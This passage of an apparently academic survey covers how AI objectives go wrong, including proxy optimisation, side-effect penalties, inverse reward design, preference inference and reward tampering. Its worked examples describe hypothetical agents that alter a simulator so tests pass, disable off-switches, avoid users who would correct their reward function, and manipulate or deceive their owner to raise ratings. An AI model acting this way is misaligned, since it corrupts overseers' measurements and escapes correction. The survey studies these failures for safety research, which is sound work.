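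Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without dividing the world into attributes. They ask how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective must contain if a very capable agent is to maximise it safely. Under their assumptions, the number of bits is at least

(1/p) · [ V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε)) ]

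Here V is the lowest performance that counts as safe, and ε is roughly the performance expected of an agent that maximises an arbitrary objective. A capable agent that tried to bring about a given outcome would have some average probability of success across the environments it might be in, and p is that average for the most attainable outcome.

If V is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues have much more extreme values in mind, where specifying one safe outcome takes terabytes and there are millions or billions of such outcomes to list. They also assume that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about another's, or that outcomes fall into known groups with unrelated values. Human preferences are more regular than that, so the real requirement could be far lower.

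In one example of a catastrophe, a coding agent manages the software of an energy grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who foresaw this trick could rule it out, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

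### Atoms that could be used for something else

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, made the best-known remark about indifferent AI: it neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms "which it can use for something else". The argument behind it has four premises:

- The AI's objective does not depend on whether people live.
- Its score keeps rising as it gets more matter and energy.
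- It could put the matter and energy in people, or in what they need to live, to that use.
- The gain from doing so exceeds the cost.

It follows that the AI's best plan uses up people or what they live on. None of the premises involves hostility. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes a later version of the argument, in which Yudkowsky describes a paperclip-maximising machine that would make fewer paperclips if it left people alive. Caplan agrees that AIs are "not automatically nice".

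*But why would the AI kill us* considers the objection that an indifferent AI might let people live because it has no particular reason to kill them. It answers that the biosphere contains a lot of energy. This is a better argument than the one about atoms, because human bodies make up less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass, and an AI could get plenty of atoms elsewhere. But people also need farmland, sunlight and breathable air, and an AI could have uses for much of that.

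The second premise is the most doubtful, since not every objective is open-ended. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, supports this premise by supposing that a superintelligent AI would have many strange preferences, including some that no amount of resources would satisfy.

### When omitted things survive

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that resources are shared, that the proxy always increases with the things it includes, and that optimisation continues to the limit. If any of these assumptions fails, things left out of the proxy can survive.

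If a person's welfare and the agent's score draw on different resources, the agent gains nothing by lowering her welfare. For example, if the house had a second hallway for people, the robot could use the first for 16 hours without harming anyone. The agent still has no reason to protect her, so it can harm her by accident. Sometimes the same action helps both her and the score, as when the robot avoids bumping into her because a collision would spill the coffee.

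Weak optimisation can also be enough. In the hallway example, the owner does better than at the start if the robot stops anywhere between 2 and 14 hours. Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, for an agent that is penalised for departing from a harmless baseline policy. Under a mild condition, a proxy can contain arbitrarily little information and still let the agent do better than the baseline at some strength of optimisation. AI companies do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop the training early. But designers cannot use the theorem to find out which strength is safe, and weaker optimisation loses some of the benefit of a capable agent.

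Bounded goals help for a similar reason. A robot that gains nothing from more than 6 hours in the hallway leaves 10 hours for people, and the owner's utility is 5.91. Bounding the goal works less well if the robot is unsure how long its deliveries will take and maximises the probability of finishing them. If 6 hours gives a 90% chance, 10 hours 99% and 15 hours 99.9%, the robot takes all the available time. *Instrumental Convergence* makes the same point about superintelligent AI, which would prefer more reliable plans whatever its goals.

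Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, and the proxy values the remaining attributes as the person does, any gain in the proxy makes her better off. With regular updates to the proxy, the process can reach the best feasible state. However, it is difficult to hold attributes constant when nobody has listed them.

### Penalties for side effects

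Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, is a method for limiting an agent's side effects without listing them. Turner and colleagues give the agent its ordinary reward R and a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return that the agent could get on auxiliary function i by taking action a in state s and then doing as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent maximises

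R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · [ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ] / [ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) ]

The fraction measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing, and shoving a guest would change these values to 7 and 9. The penalty is then λ × 4/20, or about 0.13 at the default λ of 0.67.

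The method relies on a correlation between goals. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers should have given it. The penalty applies to increases in ability as well as decreases. If it covered only decreases, an agent about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, since staying on makes it better able to pursue almost any goal.

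Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds. They compared it with an agent that had no penalty and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach.

| The agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP without a planning model | AUP with a planning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pushing a crate into a corner for good | fails | passes | passes | passes |
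| bumping into a pacing person | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| disabling its off-switch | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| saving a vase, then putting it back in danger | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The AUP agent avoided the person although its objective had no term for her welfare. In this gridworld, bumping into a person removes her, which changes the value of many random goals, just as jamming the crate in a corner does. AUP therefore protects people in the same way as crates. If the coffee robot frightens a guest without changing what the robot could achieve later, it receives no penalty. If the penalty weight λ is above 1, the agent never goes to its goal.

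*Conservative Agency* dealt only with tiny worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced harder tests based on the cellular automaton Conway's Game of Life. It described side effects as a large unsolved problem and noted that AUP needed more research before it could work in large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary reward function, which the system learned from random exploration. They measured how much an agent disturbed patterns of green cells that were not part of its reward.

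On one task, AUP cut disturbance by 61% compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and earned 11% more reward. It cut disturbance by only a quarter on another task, and by 37% on a third, where it earned less reward. Agents trained with a cruder penalty, on any change from the starting state, disturbed fewer cells on two of the static tasks but usually earned nothing on the task where new cells appeared at random. AUP therefore works beyond toy examples, though unevenly, and nothing in these tests resembles a person's welfare.

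### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, take a different approach, in which the robot treats the reward function it receives as evidence of what its designer wants. They assume that a designer has particular test environments in mind and tends to write a reward that produces good behaviour there. If the designer wrote reward q, the probability that the true reward is r is

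P(r | q) ∝ P(r) · exp(β · V(r, q)) / Z(r)

V(r, q) measures how well the robot would behave in the test environment, judged by r, if it maximised q. β measures the designer's skill, and Z(r) adjusts for the other rewards the designer could have written.

Suppose the designer tested the coffee robot in an empty house and wrote a reward that does not mention guests. The tests would have gone the same way whether a collision is worth −50, 0 or +50 points, so the robot cannot learn from them which value is right. If it considers the three equally likely and plans with their average, which is 0, it still shoves the guest, because shoving scores 7 points and asking scores 5.75. Uncertainty therefore protects her only if the robot is also cautious. Under the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot chooses the plan that does best under the worst plausible reward, so it asks.

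"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer's environment was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot then faced maps that were 5% lava. A robot that took its reward literally often drove through the lava, while one that used the method mostly avoided it, even when it had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings. Both did much worse when the designer had defined the reward by the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

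A cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one, and an accurate account of what the designer tested. If guests were in the house during the tests and the designer forgot about them, the robot will take the missing penalty as evidence that collisions do not matter.

The main idea has since become part of a broader approach that treats many kinds of human behaviour as evidence about what people want. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a single formalism for learning rewards from such evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would use their uncertainty to ask designers further questions, which leads towards agents that learn their objective during interaction.

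### Preferences in the state of a room

People also leave evidence of their preferences in the places where they live. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in a busy room, the people who use the room have probably been careful with it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, built an algorithm on this idea. It considers what a person, Alice, could have done before the robot arrived, and looks for the reward function θ that makes the present state s₀ most probable:

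P(s₀ | θ) = Σ over possible pasts of P(past, s₀ | θ)

For example, suppose Alice has a one-in-two chance of breaking the vase each time she crosses the room if she does not care about it, and no chance if she does. After five crossings, the probability that the vase is still intact is 1/32 if she does not care and 1 if she does. A robot that started with even odds and finds the vase intact should be about 97% confident that she cares.

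In the researchers' gridworlds, this information let the robot tell wanted side effects from unwanted ones. Told only to go to a door, it walked around a vase. In a room with a toy train running on a track, a robot with a simple penalty on changes broke the train to keep it in one place, while the robot that inferred preferences left it running. That robot also supplied a new battery when the train needed one, although its instructions did not mention the train. Relative reachability could not produce this behaviour, because it treated using up the battery as a side effect. The robot that inferred preferences also worked out from two apples in a basket that it should pick more.

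The method fails if Alice never had the chance to do the damage. When the vase was far from any route she would have taken, its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked into it. If the robot did not know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because she might have passed it. Shah and colleagues give the more serious example of oxygen in the air. People need it but did not put it there, so an agent using this method would not infer that they want it. The method therefore misses some of what people most depend on.

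The robot must also know how the world works and how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes she had 100 time steps to collect two apples, it concludes that she did not care much about apples. The inferred reward can also conflict with the robot's instructions, because people tend to prefer their surroundings roughly as they are and a task usually requires some change. Shah and colleagues simply added the inferred reward to the reward for the task, with an adjustable weight.

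In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to represent states and simulate actions backwards in time, which removed the need for hand-written features and a known model of the world. In the physics simulator MuJoCo, their algorithm reproduced a skill from a single state of a body performing it. That state came from a policy optimal for the skill, whereas the state of a real home reflects the compromises and unfinished jobs of several people.

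## Goals that refer to what people want

When an algorithm infers from an unbroken vase that someone cares about it, the inference assumes that she acts to get what she wants. The vase would also be unbroken if she had been trying to break it and kept missing. An objective that refers to people's intentions needs such an assumption to connect what they do with what they want. It also needs a way to express what they want in terms of the agent's world model.

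### One call at poker

Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, infers a reward function from behaviour. Most methods assume that people choose the best action or, allowing for mistakes, that they choose better actions more often. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the person is. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair explains her policy π if

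p(R) = π

In their example, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the shared cards. Only one of the 990 hands Bob could hold beats hers, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may have worked out the odds and want the money. It may also be that she is attracted to Bob, has judged from his manner that he has the better hand, and is flattering him by letting him win big. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two rewards are exact opposites in this hand.

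Even if the observer knows what Alice believes, her choice can have many explanations. Suppose she expects to gain $260 on average by calling and nothing by folding.

| What Alice wants | Score for calling | Score for folding | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| to win money | 260 | 0 | takes the highest score |
| to lose money | −260 | 0 | takes the lowest score |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | calls here whatever the scores are |
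| to call in this position | 1 | 0 | takes the highest score |
| not to call in this position | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest score |

Every row predicts the call, but a robot would help Alice win if it believed the first row and help her lose if it believed the second.

Watching Alice for longer does not show which row is correct, because each row can be extended to fit everything else she does. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the opposite planner with the opposite reward produces exactly the same policy. Every possible reward function fits, since there is always a planner that ignores its input and returns π. The ambiguity remains even though Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows what Alice would do in every situation. They also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy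 the robot follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They argue as follows:

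- Any pair that explains Alice's behaviour contains enough information to compute her policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy.
- The pairs in the last three rows consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are among the simplest.
- Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so each pair is about as simple as its opposite.
- A pair that people would find reasonable has to state how biased Alice is and in which situations. This is information that the policy does not contain, so the reasonable pair is more complex than the ones in the last three rows.

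The last step is a conjecture supported by examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Anyone giving a reasonable account of a buyer must judge how much of her offer reflects this effect and how much reflects what she wants. Such judgements vary between cultures and individuals, and people sometimes revise their own when somebody argues with them.

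Psychologists may yet find a short theory of human bias. That would undermine the conjecture, but the opposite pair would still be about as simple as the right one. The argument depends on a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one any chosen pair could have the shortest description. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they could not have learned these from observation alone. Examining Alice's internal reasoning might also help. If she were a program, we could tell from her code whether she was weighing her cards or Bob's behaviour, but only if the variable called "card estimate" really was an estimate of the cards.

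### What the usual assumptions cost

Hardly anyone would take the second row seriously. If we assume that people choose better actions more often, we can rule out the rows where Alice takes the lowest score or has no preferences. But this assumption doesn't rule out the fourth row, in which she simply wants to call.

The usual version of this assumption makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the action's value including its later consequences, and σ measures how erratic the person is. The observer can then work backwards from how often she chooses each action:

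Q(call) − Q(fold) = σ · ln[ P(call) / P(fold) ]

If Alice calls nine times out of ten, calling is worth 2.2σ more to her than folding. The formula does not reveal whether the difference comes from the call itself or from what she expects to follow. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work in economics and machine learning, explain that if a reward function r fits her behaviour, so does

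r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) − h(s)

for any function h of the state. To find the true reward, researchers commonly assume that they know her discount factor γ, that she has accurate beliefs about what her actions lead to, and that in every state they already know the reward of one action. Rawat and Rust call the last assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit her behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what she would do in new circumstances.

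These assumptions can work well in a narrow domain. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Travellers have few aims when choosing a route and are fairly good at pursuing them.

In less familiar settings, a small error in an observer's assumptions can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error in the reward on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or how the environment works, none of the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that typical errors are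 this large.

People also depart systematically from the standard models. Someone may prefer $10 today to $11 tomorrow, yet prefer $11 in 31 days to $10 in 30. No fixed discount factor can explain both preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that the behaviour of people who discount in such ways is not enough to identify the policy that would be best for them.

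In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that some biases made a person's rewards harder for a robot to infer and others made them easier, as long as the robot knew which bias the person had. Wrongly assuming ordinary noisy rationality harmed the robot's inferences far more than the biases themselves did. In one case, a short-sighted person headed for a nearby reward because she could not see a larger one further away. A robot that assumed she could see both would conclude that the larger reward was not worth much more to her.

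Researchers can make their models of people more accurate, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) extends these models to people who are still learning how to get what they want. But Skalse and Abate think no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error.

### Things that exist in someone's picture of the world

Even if the robot knows exactly how its owner's choices depend on her wants, it still has to work out what those wants are about. If she wants her guests to feel welcome, she cares about something she can't observe directly and has to infer from their faces and remarks. Statisticians call this a latent variable. She chooses actions based on her estimate of how welcome they feel, but she wants them to actually feel welcome.

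Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* illustrates the difference with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but she doesn't notice it in the pictures. In another, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and she ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that she prefers mass killings to stay out of the news.

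It seems obvious that an AI should serve what a person cares about and not her estimate of it, but this goal is hard to define when what she cares about exists only in her world model. If she cares about the happiness of ghosts, for example, there is no fact about whether they are happy, because ghosts don't exist. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. An AI that uses her model may make bad predictions, but if it uses a better model of its own, the things she values may be undefined in it.

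Asking her to rank the AI's possible actions does not avoid the problem. She cannot foresee all their effects, and she may lack the concepts to understand some of the actions, just as a premodern thinker would have lacked the concepts to understand genetic engineering.

Many human concepts refer to real patterns in the world. Wentworth's example is trees, which even an alien could recognise as a pattern, because examining one tree reveals something about others. It is less clear whether "feeling welcome" is enough like "tree" for a robot with a very different world model to recognise it.

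Choices also cannot reveal everything a person values. Someone may care about the happiness of people she will never meet, but if nothing she does affects them, her choices don't show how much she cares. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx calls predicting the rest of someone's values from such a limited sample the value generalization problem.

### When the agent's own model changes

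A similar mismatch can arise inside a single agent. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) considers what happens when an agent's goal refers to things in its world model, or ontology, and the agent then adopts a better model. For example, the goal might be to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum model, which may not include them at all, so the goal may lose its meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

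His proposed solution is to translate the goal. The agent looks for a mapping φ from states of the new model to states of the old one that preserves, as nearly as possible, what each action does and what the agent senses. It then gives each new state the utility of the old states it maps to:

new utility(s) = expected old utility of φ(s)

De Blanc tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, then discovers that it has five. A simple search found a mapping from the new places to the old ones. It matches the ends to the ends, the new second place to the old second and the new fourth to the old third, and it splits the new middle place about evenly between the old second and third. Because the right-hand ends match, the agent still goes to the right-hand end.

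If the goal had been to stand at the third of the four places, the same mapping would send the agent to the fourth of the five. That is correct if the programmers chose the third place because it was next to the right-hand end. But if they chose it because it was two steps from the left-hand end, the agent should go to the third of the five. The agent cannot tell from the structure of the two models which they meant.

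De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. He also mentions that defining the goal by the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the crisis, since these stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this option because people care about effects on the world, and a sensory signal is only a proxy for those effects.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, shows what can go wrong with goals about inputs, and proposes an alternative. Earlier work had imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations, and had argued that agents rewarded through their observations would use it. Hibbard's agent first learns a model q from its history h of actions and observations, and then calculates utility from what the model implies about the world:

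u(h) = Σ over z of P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the model's hidden states. In one of his examples, the agent earns a point whenever its action matches a hidden true-or-false variable. It can work out the variable's value by continuing to watch its surroundings. If it feeds itself false observations, it gradually loses track of the value until it is right only half the time, so it doesn't use the box.

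The same reasoning applies to goals about people. An agent whose utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy gains nothing by rewiring its camera to show him looking well, because its model records that the camera no longer carries information about him. Hibbard shows this with examples, not a general proof. He also points out that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep observing it.

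The designers have to write the goal before the agent has learned its model, so they supply a specification, such as John Smith's name, address and photographs. The agent then searches its model for something that matches. If it finds nothing, it fails or goes on learning. Hibbard assumes a matching algorithm exists and does not discuss how it works. This leaves much of the pointers problem unsolved, because a variable for John Smith's medical records might match a description of his health nearly as well as the variable for his health does.

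### Rewards that mix ends with means

A learned reward can refer to the right person and the right things and still misrepresent what she wants. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case an assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

Marklund and colleagues, whose three-state example showed an agent getting stuck on a stepping stone, also explain how ordinary reward learning can produce the faulty reward. In the standard method, people compare short stretches of behaviour, and the reward is learned on the assumption that they judge each stretch by the rewards in it. But people also consider where a stretch ends. If they add the value of its final state, that value is learned as if it were reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with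 unlimited data from comparisons of single moves, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

For the numbers in the earlier example, the rewards and values are as follows, with values measured relative to the common state.

| State | True reward | Value, which the method learns as reward |
|---|---|---|
| common state | 0 | 0 |
| stepping stone | −1 | 97.1 |
| goal | 100 | 99.0 |

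Under the learned reward, staying on the stepping stone earns 97.1 points per step, while travelling to the goal and restarting earns about 1.9, so the agent again stays where it is. If the learned reward were instead a blend of true reward and value, the agent would still stay once value made up slightly more than 2% of the blend. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing leads to the worst outcome in this example if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

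Rewarding progress is not always harmful. The formula with h in Rawat and Rust's survey adds the value of the state the agent reaches and subtracts the value of the state it leaves, so an agent that stays put gets no extra reward (when γ is 1). If the agent is instead rewarded just for being in a promising state, it can keep getting extra reward by staying there.

Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more realistic settings. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder it was supposed to use to reach a key. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Professional therapists start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. The AI's reward is learned from the choices of people who want the patient to recover. But if that reward goes up with each short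 success, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI scores highest by repeating the first exercise forever rather than helping the patient recover.

### Understanding what people want and pursuing it

Language models are trained on a great deal of text in which people say what they want, explain one another's mistakes and argue about what is reasonable. A model that predicts such text well plausibly has internal representations of concepts such as "healthy", "offended" and "welcome". It can also infer that a poker player with a full house probably wants the money. Some people conclude that the problems of identifying what people want and referring to it are largely solved.

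This helps somewhat with the pointers problem, because the owner's wish can correspond to something in an agent that has the concept of a welcome guest. It helps less with identification, because what people write is also behaviour, and someone who systematically wrote the opposite of what she wanted could have produced the same text. That people are mostly sincere is a sensible normative assumption, but it has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's statements about their values changed with the order of the questions.

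An agent can understand perfectly what people want without having the objective of bringing it about. Suppose the coffee robot's world model represents both whether the guests felt welcome and whether the owner reports that they did. Its designers train it on her reports from 100 evenings, 97 of which were correct. An objective based on the guests' feelings fits the training signal on 97 evenings, while one based on her reports fits it on all 100. Training therefore favours the wrong objective, even though the robot understands the difference and could represent the right one.

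Some recent evidence suggests that the values a language model expresses differ from those it pursues. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) contains 4,335 tasks, spread over 394 simulated environments, in which an agent has to act on one value at the expense of another. In a preliminary test, four mainstream models received the same items both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out. The same model often showed strikingly different values in the two forms, so a model's answers about values are weak evidence of how it will act. The comparison does not show that the models misunderstood human values, or that their conduct was worse than their answers. The paper also finds that an agent's values depend increasingly on its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions, so part of the difference may come from outside the model.

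A machine that can reason about morality would not necessarily close the gap either. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes systems that act in line with our values from artificial moral agents that would share them. According to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone can build such agents soon, and their values might differ from ours, especially if they were autonomous.

One way to tell whether an agent's objective refers to what a person wants is to change what she wants while keeping the agent's other sources of reward the same. Suppose a robot's owner no longer wants coffee and would like tea instead. A robot that is rewarded for each cup of coffee it delivers may know this and still bring coffee. If its objective is for her to have what she wants, knowing this gives it a reason to make tea.

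## When people supply the reward and the agent can influence them

A robot that is supposed to bring its owner whatever she wants needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded. Suppose she gives a rating from 0 to 10 each evening on a tablet, which sends the number to the robot as its reward. The robot now relies on her to measure its success. It can raise the rating by making better coffee, but also by typing in a 10 while she is out of the room, hiding a spill from her, or persuading her to be more generous.

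### What a reward is evidence of

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with the way its reward reaches it. Such an agent has to learn from experience what its reward depends on, and at least two hypotheses fit that experience equally well. One is that reward depends on how satisfied the owner is, as the designers intended. The other is that it depends on the number the tablet sends. As long as nobody tampers with the tablet, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so by Bayes' rule the evidence leaves their relative odds unchanged:

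P(number | data) / P(satisfaction | data) = P(number) / P(satisfaction)

The robot could test whether its reward is people's satisfaction or the number on the tablet by typing in a 10 after an evening of bad coffee. It would receive a 10, because the tablet's number is what physically reaches it. That result would count against the satisfaction hypothesis, and no result could count against the number hypothesis in the same way.

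Suppose honest ratings average 7, the robot expects to work for 1,000 evenings, and it gives the number hypothesis a probability of 1%. Tampering earns 3 extra points every evening if that hypothesis is right, and loses one evening's 7 points if it is wrong. The expected gain from the experiment is 0.01 × 3,000 − 0.99 × 7, or about 23 points, so the robot should try it.

The general argument rests on six assumptions. The first is that the agent can form hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that talks to a depressed patient. It could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it was as good as the therapist at guessing what caused the depression and what might relieve it. Critics reply that an agent may be very good at this and still never form a hypothesis about where its reward comes from.

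The agent must also rationally weigh the costs and benefits of learning, which some designs deliberately avoid. A pessimistic agent skips any experiment that it predicts could go badly. A quantiliser picks at random from the better options in a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, so it seldom does anything strange. Many developers already keep their agents close to an imitation of human behaviour. Cohen expects this approach to become much less useful once agents generally outperform people.

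The agent must also not start with a strong bias against the number hypothesis. A chess program that has only seen chessboards may well have such a bias, since "the world is a chessboard" is a much simpler theory than "the world contains a computer that simulates a chessboard and stores the result in memory". A household robot already has to model tablets and owners, so the number hypothesis adds little complexity. In the example, the robot would leave the tablet alone only if its initial probability for that hypothesis was below about 0.23%.

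The experiment must also lose the agent little. A robot that plans 1,000 evenings ahead would lose little by trying it, but one that plans only ten ahead would lose about 6.6 points on average. This is why Cohen and colleagues list short planning horizons as a possible remedy, but many developers will want agents that plan over long periods.

The fifth assumption is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. Designers can try to supply such an argument. Cohen has proposed sealing an agent in a room with a human operator for each episode, and ending the episode if anything threatens the seal. The agent could still persuade the operator, however, and Cohen doubts that many developers would go to this trouble unless the law required it.

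Finally, the argument assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in a contest that can be won. This matters because the owner would want her tablet back. The assumption almost defines "sufficiently advanced", so the argument does not apply to agents that people can still outwit, and it does not predict when agents that people cannot outwit might arrive.

An agent that controls its reward can always make the supply a little more secure. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. Like Yudkowsky's argument about atoms, this conclusion depends on the agent never having enough resources.

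### Tampering with the code, the sensors and the person

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides the problem by what the agent interferes with. The "implemented reward function" is the actual program that turns information about the world into a number.

- In reward function tampering, the agent changes this program or its output. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.
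- In feedback tampering, the agent influences the feedback from which people train or update the program. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a kind of reward function tampering.
- In input tampering, the program stays the same but receives false information. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to have arrived, and stops driving.

The coffee robot could do all three. It could rewrite the rule that converts ratings into reward, coax its owner into giving higher ratings, or hide the spill. Everitt and colleagues leave open a different problem, in which the agent exploits a badly written rule without interfering with anything.

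Against the first two, they develop an idea that they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary agent adds up the rewards it will receive, each calculated by whatever reward function is in force at the time. The alternative is to score all future states by the function in force now, at time k:

ordinary plan: maximise Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

plan by the current function: maximise Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

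Here Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ represents the reward function's settings at that time. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per coffee and has time to make ten. It could instead spend the time for one coffee raising the rate to 100 points, then make nine. Under the ordinary plan, this is worth 900 points, compared with 10 for leaving the rate alone. If the robot scores the coffees by the current reward function, tampering earns it only 9 points, one fewer than if it leaves the rate alone.

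This creates a new problem when the owner has a good reason to change the reward function, for example because she now prefers tea. If the robot foresees that it will make tea after the change, it has a reason to avoid her, because making tea earns nothing under the current function. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a second version, which plans as if it would keep making coffee whatever she did to its reward function. This version has no reason to avoid the change or to bring it about.

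A small gridworld illustrates the difference. The agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user will correct the function if the agent visits, and the agent can also alter it by stepping on switches. An ordinary agent does best by switching on rewards for both rocks and diamonds and collecting everything. An agent that plans by its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its behaviour avoids the user and gathers rocks. One that plans by the current function but ignores future changes to it passes the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

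The result depends on assumptions that can fail in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, the agent may rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Planning with the current function also does not prevent input tampering. To address that, Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's proposal to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

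### Changing people so that they are easier to satisfy

When an agent's reward depends on a person's judgement, the agent can change its reward function by changing that person. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this "corrupting the reward generator". An AI meant to serve human values could raise its score by changing people instead of serving them better. Hibbard proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time. If today's people judge tomorrow's outcomes, the AI gains nothing by making tomorrow's people easier to please.

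Armstrong describes the same problem in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. An AI told to satisfy human preferences might in effect maximise each possible utility function u on condition that the person agrees to u. If the robot can earn 10 points when its owner wants coffee and 40 when she wants silence, it has a reason to talk her into wanting silence. If the designers had measured coffee on a scale ten times larger, it would have a reason to talk her into wanting coffee instead.

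In an honest process, a person's final values should not depend heavily on how the designers happened to scale the options, so Armstrong considers treating such dependence as a warning sign. But this test fails if the AI turns the person into a yes-man, because a yes-man is useful to it on almost any scale, and the warning sign would not appear. Armstrong also discusses using counterfactual preferences, meaning those the person would have had if the AI had not influenced them, though it isn't fully clear how to define these.

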